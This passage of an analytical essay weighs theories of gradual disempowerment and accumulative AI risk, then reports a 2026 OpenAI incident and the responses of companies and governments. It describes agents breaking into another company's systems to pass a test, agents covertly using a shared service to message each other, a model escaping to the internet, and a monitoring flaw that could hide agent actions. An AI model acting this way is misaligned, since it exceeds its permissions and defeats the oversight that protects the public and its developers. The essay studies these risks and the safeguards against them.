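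The notes then describe a hypothetical world of this kind. About 20 leading developers compete for customers. People come to think it is fine for AI systems to spend resources on pointless projects of their own, and they prefer assistants that play down the long-term danger. Those who object launch fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. This scenario requires AI systems that are somewhat misaligned but do not seek power. According to the notes, it probably would not last, because people could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, and those systems would either solve the problem or turn out to be dangerous in a more familiar way.

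This is also more concrete than much of the original paper. A commenter on the online post *Gradual disempowerment* had asked for more specific scenarios and factual claims, but acknowledged that the paper's discussion of rentier states provided some.

Researchers have since tried to explain particular steps. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) blames short-sighted policymaking. It argues that public outrage over selected issues makes human debate look inefficient, so governments delegate more decisions to AI, and officials and citizens then lose the skills they would need to challenge those decisions. The early steps are easy to imagine, but the paper's conclusion that people could never regain control is harder to support, because people can relearn lost skills.

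*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) mathematically models a person who takes advice from an AI system with a different aim, and whose reliance on the system can change over time. Such a model can show that a system limited to giving advice might still gain influence, but not how much real people would come to rely on one.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment in people's actual use of AI models, and distinguishes it from the more permanent kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It also suggests how one might lead to the other. Before workers compete with independent AI systems, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams work faster, they could win most of the business even if their work reflects human values less well. Important work would then gradually reflect human values less, even though people were still doing part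 of it.

### Would people adapt in time?

Both of these slow routes assume that people fail to stop a process that takes years. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks this is the main weakness of both theories. He argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include feedback that makes the risks worse but none that limits them, and that they treat people as onlookers.

Jedlička can point to many past examples of resistance. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded limits on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier protesters. Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths. For example, the European Union's stronger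 protections for workers might soften the effects of unemployment, while China's government could restrict AI more directly. A worldwide loss of influence would have to happen despite all these differences.

The main point of his criticism is fair, but he slightly overstates it. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative route includes partial recoveries within a worsening overall trend. Kulveit and colleagues discuss why people might fail to coordinate, and they propose remedies such as taxes on AI revenue and required human oversight. They also warn that countries that adopt these measures might fall behind those that do not.

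The historical examples don't all support optimism either. The Luddites did not stop machines from spreading, and Jedlička notes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. He also links the printing press to the religious conflicts of early modern Europe, which suggests that adapting to a new technology can be slow and bloody. He warns that fear of advanced AI could cause major social upheaval even before the technology arrives. Resistance might then keep people from gradually losing influence but also cause the shock that Kasirzadeh fears.

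Speed matters as much as willingness to resist. If disruptions in the toy calculation arrive twice as often, society regains only 1.5 points between them instead of 3, for a net loss of 3.5 points each time. Its resilience then falls below 20 after 23 disruptions instead of 41. Because the disruptions are also closer together, this takes little more than a quarter of the time. Kulveit and colleagues point out that society took decades to become aware of the dangers of spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media, and that AI could produce subtler versions of all three.

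*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* replies that slow problems are easier to understand as they develop, and that people could use AI to help solve them. Researchers could then work first on sudden takeovers and coups, which might allow no time to respond. This argument is strongest for harms that people can see and reverse, such as a rise in unemployment, and weaker for changes that remove the means of responding. For example, strikes and tax protests would lose much of their force once a government no longer needed its citizens' labour or taxes.

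### Could society recover?

Kasirzadeh acknowledges that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, but argues that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one region can quickly become global. COVID-19, for example, began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the world.

This is good evidence that harm can spread, but not that it can be permanent. Economies and supply chains recovered from the pandemic's disruption, and the connections that spread the virus also helped scientists share data and companies distribute vaccines. The perfect storm scenario ends with the world at war and at risk of irreversible collapse, but it also does not explain what would stop the survivors from rebuilding over the following centuries. Rodriguez judged extinction unlikely even after disasters that kill most of humanity, and the scenario gives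 no reason to think its survivors would do worse.

Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that is not existential. This version is much easier to defend because it requires only that weakened societies suffer more from a shock. It would still justify a lot of work on smaller harms.

Kulveit and colleagues better explain why the harm could be permanent. After a war or a blackout, people can still work, vote and organise, and institutions still need them. In a disempowered society, people would have lost these means of recovery. Past regimes that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because they depended on people, but a regime that ran on AI might not collapse.

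That explanation holds only if people in every major country lose every realistic means of regaining influence. A large country that kept its government dependent on its citizens could offer an example, and perhaps support, to people elsewhere. It might also fall behind richer, more automated rivals, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. The outcome would depend on how large an advantage automation gave and whether countries could agree to limit it, and neither is known.

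### Which measurements would show resilience falling?

Critics can object that the accumulative hypothesis is too complex to be useful, because nobody could track thousands of small harms and how they interact. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic and is a reason for better monitoring. She wants separate bodies to watch particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks that spread between banks.

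Investigators can measure how long recovery takes, even though they cannot observe the 100 points in the toy calculation. If hospitals needed two days to restore services after one software failure and five days after a similar failure three years later, that would suggest a loss of resilience. Regulators could also test whether staff can still run a power station or a payment system without AI. These tests would be most informative if repeated regularly, because a single result does not show a trend.

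Loss of influence needs different measurements. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking:

- AI's share of economic output, separately from the shares of labour and capital.
- The fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and how much money they spend without supervision.
- The proportion of popular books, videos and other material that people create.
- The complexity of new laws, as a rough sign of whether citizens can understand them.
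- How well elections and other democratic methods still change what governments do.

A fall in labour's share of US output from 60% to 30% would not settle the main disagreement. It would match the first step of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, but their critic also expects wages to disappear. A more useful test would be whether governments that receive less of their revenue from workers also become less responsive to voters. Researchers could test this by comparing countries that automate at different speeds, long before any loss of influence became permanent.

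Kulveit and colleagues admit that they often have no outside standard for judging how well an institution serves people. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* raises a related worry that their argument assumes institutions already serve people well enough to correct their mistakes. If public understanding has already declined too far, a society might not recognise the warning signs or agree on how to respond.

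### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics believe that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argues that the idea of existential risk works mainly as an "ideological distraction" from the concentration of computing power and from companies that profit by collecting personal data. It responds to two 2025 works that predict superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade.

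This objection is much weaker against the accumulative hypothesis, which treats surveillance and concentrated wealth as part of the existential danger. Kasirzadeh hopes that her approach will bring together researchers who study present harms and those who study extinction. Such agreement would be a benefit of accepting the hypothesis, but it would not be a reason to think the hypothesis true. Present harms deserve attention whether or not they lead to anything worse.

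El Louadi claims that talk of extinction is convenient for companies and that it distracts people from present harms. Even if it is convenient, the danger of extinction could still be real. The claim about distraction is easier to check. An experiment could give one group articles about extinction, another group articles about present harms such as bias, and a third group neither, then ask everyone how much they worry about each danger. If warnings about extinction are a distraction, the first group should worry less about present harms than the third. If the first group worried more about both dangers, that would count against the claim.

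Such an experiment would measure what individuals think, but a legislature or research funder could neglect present harms even if the public cared about them. Testing that would require comparing budgets and laws from before and after warnings about extinction became common. The comparison would have to account for growth in AI research funding overall, because funding for work on present harms could rise every year and still become a smaller share of the total.

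There is also reason to expect slow harms to receive too little attention, regardless of what people say about extinction. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that a single catastrophe is easier to imagine and describe than harm that develops through repeated everyday use of AI, where no single event clearly breaks a rule. OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability also exclude slow harms that society could still correct.

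## Do small incidents predict large ones, or help to prevent them?

Small harms can weaken a society, but people can also learn from them. A run of minor incidents may help researchers estimate how often to expect a major one, much as seismologists use small earthquakes to estimate the rate of large ones. A minor incident may also alarm people enough to change what they do, which makes a major one less likely. But the more people fix after minor incidents, the less reliably those incidents predict major ones. If an airline finds and fixes the cause of every minor incident, for example, a long record of them is a poor guide to its next flight.

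### Heinrich's triangle

The idea that minor accidents predict major ones owes much to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance official who published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He estimated that for every workplace accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers drew these figures as a triangle, with the single major injury at the top. Many concluded that a factory that halved its near misses could expect to halve its major injuries too.

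Heinrich meant his ratio for accidents of the same kind. If many people slip on the same wet staircase, it is largely luck whether someone gets a bruise or a broken neck. The minor injuries are therefore good evidence of the risk of serious ones, and drying the stairs prevents both.

The ratio doesn't hold when managers add together accidents with different causes. In 2005 a tower at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled with flammable liquid, and the explosion that followed killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had mistaken falling rates of personal injury for a sign that its refineries were well protected against fires and explosions. Injury rates can fall because of measures such as handrails and gloves, which don't keep a tower from overfilling.

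With AI, too, even many biased hiring decisions are almost no evidence about the chance of a biological attack. The Hugging Face incident is better evidence about some larger dangers, because an agent that breaks into another company's systems to pass a test might break into a hospital's for the same reason, with much worse results. It is weaker evidence about a permanent escape from human control, which would require several other abilities.

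### From a thousand incidents to one disaster

Statisticians can try to quantify the link between small and large incidents of the same kind. The sizes of some disasters roughly follow a power law, in which events become rarer by a constant factor each time their size grows tenfold. If *N* incidents each kill at least one person, the expected number that kill at least *x* people is *N* × *x*^−α, where the tail exponent α determines how quickly large events become rare. The table uses *N* = 1,000.

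| Tail exponent | Expected to kill 10 or more | Expected to kill 100 or more | Expected to kill 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

The exponent also determines which incidents cause most of the deaths. With an exponent of 1, incidents that kill between 1 and 10 people cause about 2,300 deaths in total, and so do incidents that kill between 100 and 1,000. With an exponent of 2, the totals are about 1,800 and 18. A regulator who concentrated on small incidents would address nearly all of the danger if the exponent were 2, but would miss most of it if the exponent were 1.

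These estimates assume that the same process produces events of every size. A self-driving car that misjudges a corner can kill only the few people nearby, far fewer than 1,000. But if a faulty update made every car in a large fleet misjudge corners on the same morning, thousands of people could die, and records of single crashes would not show how likely such a failure was.

The method is least useful for the largest catastrophes. Even with an exponent of 1, a thousand incidents imply only about a one-in-a-million chance of an event that kills 800 million people, the forecasting tournament's threshold. That is little comfort, because people who fear such an event have in mind something different in kind from an ordinary accident, such as a disease that spreads by itself or an AI system that pursues survivors. Nobody could estimate the danger of a pandemic from a record of car crashes, because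 crashes don't spread from person to person.

### What do incident databases count?

Extrapolation also needs good records. The AI Incident Database collects reports from the public, which its editors group into incidents. Grey and Segerie put its total at more than 1,000 in September 2025, including cases in which an AI system nearly caused harm. The OECD's monitor uses software to find AI incidents in news reports. Both projects depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover.

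A rising count of reported incidents can mean more harm, more reporting or both. If 100 incidents happen in one year and people report 20 of them, and the next year only 80 happen but people report half, the count doubles while the true number falls by a fifth. The count also depends on how much people use AI. If people use it ten times as much and incidents triple, total harm has probably grown even though each use has become safer.

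Uneven reporting distorts the tail exponent too. Suppose the true exponent is 2, so that ten of 1,000 incidents kill at least ten people. If journalists cover all ten but only a tenth of the other 990, the database holds 109 incidents and the exponent appears to be about 1.04. Extrapolating from these records would give about 0.08 expected incidents with 1,000 or more deaths, roughly 80 times the true figure.

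The number of agent incidents in 2026 depends heavily on what is counted. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, which California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls one of 80 known incidents at OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. In October OpenAI said it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* counts systems instead, and says that agents from four companies breached hundreds of them. OpenAI had been reviewing its models' past activity since July, so its numbers partly depend on how thoroughly it searched.

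Incident counts may rise again as more governments require reports. California has required large developers to report critical incidents since January 2026, and several bills in Congress would impose similar duties nationally, according to *United States*, a summary of the new rules by the lawyer Tam. The number of unauthorised actions per million agent tasks would be a more informative measure, if monitoring stayed the same from year to year.

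### When does a warning work?

A small incident can be useful even if it can't be used to estimate how often large ones will happen. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The phrase usually means an event alarming enough to make people act but small enough for them to recover from. Such an event gives engineers a real failure to study and makes it harder for officials to dismiss the danger as science fiction.

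Nuclear power offers examples of a warning that failed and one that worked. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators wrongly believed the reactor had plenty of cooling water and cut back the emergency supply. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes, so the incident did no serious damage. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which designed the reactor, warned in internal memos that the same mistake at higher power could damage the core, but the company did not send new instructions to other plants.

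In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open on another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, which was running near full power at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators also cut back the emergency water. More than two hours passed before anyone blocked the leak, and part of the core melted. The accident released little radiation, but it frightened the public and the industry. Later that year, power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, partly to share lessons from incidents at every plant.

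The Davis-Besse incident had the same cause as the larger accident, so it was an excellent predictor, but it didn't prevent the accident because the engineers' advice never reached the operators who needed it. OpenAI also had an early warning in June 2026, when its staff discovered that agents were using a shared service as a message board and let the test continue. In both cases people noticed the problem, but those who could have changed the outcome did not act in time.

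Repeated warnings can also make people less alert. Hot gas had damaged the seals on several space shuttle flights before Challenger's, and NASA's managers came to accept the damage because those crews had landed safely. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on the allegation. If it is true, and most of those incidents caused no obvious harm, staff could easily have begun to treat them as normal.

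People who agree that an incident was alarming may still disagree about its cause. Bonta calls the July attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth ahead of safety, while the company's spokesperson told CBS News that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem. A court order against OpenAI could do a lot of good if Bonta is right, but it would leave the same danger at other laboratories if the company is right. Both may be right, since a careless company can have a problem that careful ones have too, but the argument over blame could delay work on either cause.

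The most serious objection is that a large harm may arrive before anyone can act on a small one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers a future in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. It warns that new laws, institutions and physical defences often take years to put in place, so governments that waited for the new capabilities to appear would act too late. The argument depends on this sharp acceleration, so it does not apply to a danger that grows over decades, which could give a society several chances to learn.

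A warning can also provoke the wrong response. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that a major terrorist attack using AI could lead to unpredictable, heavy-handed regulation, including mandatory surveillance and limits on distributing models. Some of these measures might reduce the danger, but officials who draft rules in a panic are more likely to focus on preventing a repeat of the attack than on preventing different ones.

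### What the companies changed

After the July attack, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and set deadlines for dealing with suspicious behaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert suggests a breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Under this rule, the staff on call in June might have stopped the test instead of letting it run.

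The changes did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a configuration error in the system that looks up internet addresses and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found before resuming on 1 October.

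One of these flaws was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites use. According to The Straits Times, a February change to Brotli's source code had already fixed the flaw, but nobody knew then that it was a security problem, and no new version was released. Brotli's developers released one after OpenAI reported the flaw. An incident inside one company therefore led to a repair that protected many others, which is similar to what the nuclear industry's institute was supposed to achieve.

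OpenAI published a fuller account of its safeguards on 18 November. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. The Hugging Face incident showed that it could not rely on isolation alone, and it does not yet trust alignment to prevent harm during training. It also monitors all internal use of models with access to tools. A central control can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on the job's own software. This addresses a weakness from July, when the company took days to find and shut down every version of the models involved.

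OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases, and cites its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as an example. That decision is better evidence of a change in behaviour than a new policy document, because it delayed a product. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers should also have to document their safety arguments before continuing any major training run that rewards a model for completing tasks. It compares this with practice in aviation and nuclear power, but says full safety cases of that standard are still an aspiration.

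Most of the evidence that the new safeguards work comes from OpenAI. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI has given four outside organisations access to some of its models and internal records, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run of this kind. The value of this work will depend partly on whether the assessors can publish findings unwelcome to OpenAI.

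### What governments changed

OpenAI linked the outside assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it agreed to independent checks of its safety controls. The accord is voluntary, which reflects the US administration's general preference for industry-led safeguards. Several bills in Congress would require audits, incident reports or the ability to shut down dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November.

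Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced one of these bills, the AI Kill Switch Act, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the July attack. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the incident that apparently prompted it.

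In September OpenAI asked Congress for binding rules that would require testing, independent assessment and incident reporting, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI later cited its own incidents as a reason for stronger standards across the industry. Rules that apply to every company would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful, but they could also favor large companies over small competitors with fewer lawyers.

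Much of the remaining resistance concerns whether national rules should replace stricter state laws. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill on oversight of the most advanced models, would have barred states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Democrat Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, now wants it to override only weaker state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her Republican co-author had not agreed to the change by the end of November.

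The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and have promised to investigate AI companies. House members from both parties have also formed a group that plans to assess the causes of AI failures quickly and advise Congress on its response. But the president can still veto bills, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) considers the scope and timing of any new laws uncertain. The law firm thought Congress might restrict exports of AI chips before the new members arrived in January.

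California acted sooner, suing OpenAI on 16 November after investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. The state is seeking financial penalties and court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices. The lawsuit relies on existing laws about public nuisance and unfair business practices, so the state did not have to wait for a law written for AI agents. On 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for countries to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Business Standard.

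### What would have happened anyway?

Some of what followed the July attack had other causes. OpenAI's August pause came after both the attack and early evidence that Astra might be a Critical model, and either might have been enough to prompt it. OpenAI presents its later pause as a sacrifice made for safety. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for new models by six weeks, but said it had decided to do so independently of any safety incidents.

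Public opinion is just as hard to interpret. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Someone angry about electricity bills and someone afraid of escaped agents could have given the same answer. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that electricity bills and land use mattered a great deal. The poll can't show how these people would have voted without the attack.

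The link between an incident and later precautions is clearest for detailed engineering changes. OpenAI removed vulnerable shared services after agents had used one as a message board, and it is hard to think of another reason for the timing. Researchers can infer from this that the incident changed the company's precautions, but not that it prevented a disaster. A pause may also let less careful competitors catch up, in which case the total risk might fall by less than the risk at OpenAI, or even rise. OpenAI says it does not know whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

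Five years without a major accident would be only weak evidence that the response to smaller incidents had reduced the risk. If that response halved the annual chance of a major accident from 2% to 1%, the chance of five years without one would rise from about 90% to 95%. Researchers could learn more by giving the same AI agents the same tasks with and without each new safeguard, and by comparing companies that adopted a safeguard at different times.

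### Holding the inquiry before the disaster

People can start learning from an accident before it happens. In October 2026 researchers at Harvard Kennedy School's Belfer Center published a "pre-mortem" of a hypothetical major terrorist attack involving AI. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and work backwards to find why. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette that the summer's incidents had not prompted the project. He hoped it would help to prevent an attack or, failing that, lead to a better-informed debate afterwards, so that it did not happen again.

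The researchers used the threshold in California's SB 53, which is 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. They expect such an attack to involve either a poorly protected commercial model or an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. A company that keeps control of its model can combine filters, monitoring of conversations and checks on users. The company loses most of these protections once people run copies on their own computers, and some users retrain the copies to stop refusing harmful requests.

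Casper also says that open-weight models reliably follow the best closed ones by about six months. Defenders can therefore plan for a specific deadline. If a closed model shows a dangerous level of hacking skill in July, for example, hospitals and power companies have until about January to strengthen their systems before a freely available model may match it. Restrictions on the closed model would provide that time, but the systems would still need to be repaired.

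Casper believes that a major incident will eventually happen, because dangerous AI capabilities tend to spread. This spread makes an attack more likely, but, as in the cybercrime example, capability alone does not determine the risk. Casper also says that governments can reduce the rate of such incidents and make them easier to endure. His forecast therefore supports preparing for an attack more than it helps estimate when one will come.

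A pre-mortem also covers only the failures its writers imagine. The Belfer researchers note that companies and governments mainly test for biological, chemical and cyber dangers, while the article in Breaking Defense argues that AI laboratories should treat conventional terrorism just as seriously. Even an accurate forecast is useless if nobody acts on it, as happened at Babcock & Wilcox, where engineers had in effect written a pre-mortem of Three Mile Island more than a year before the accident.
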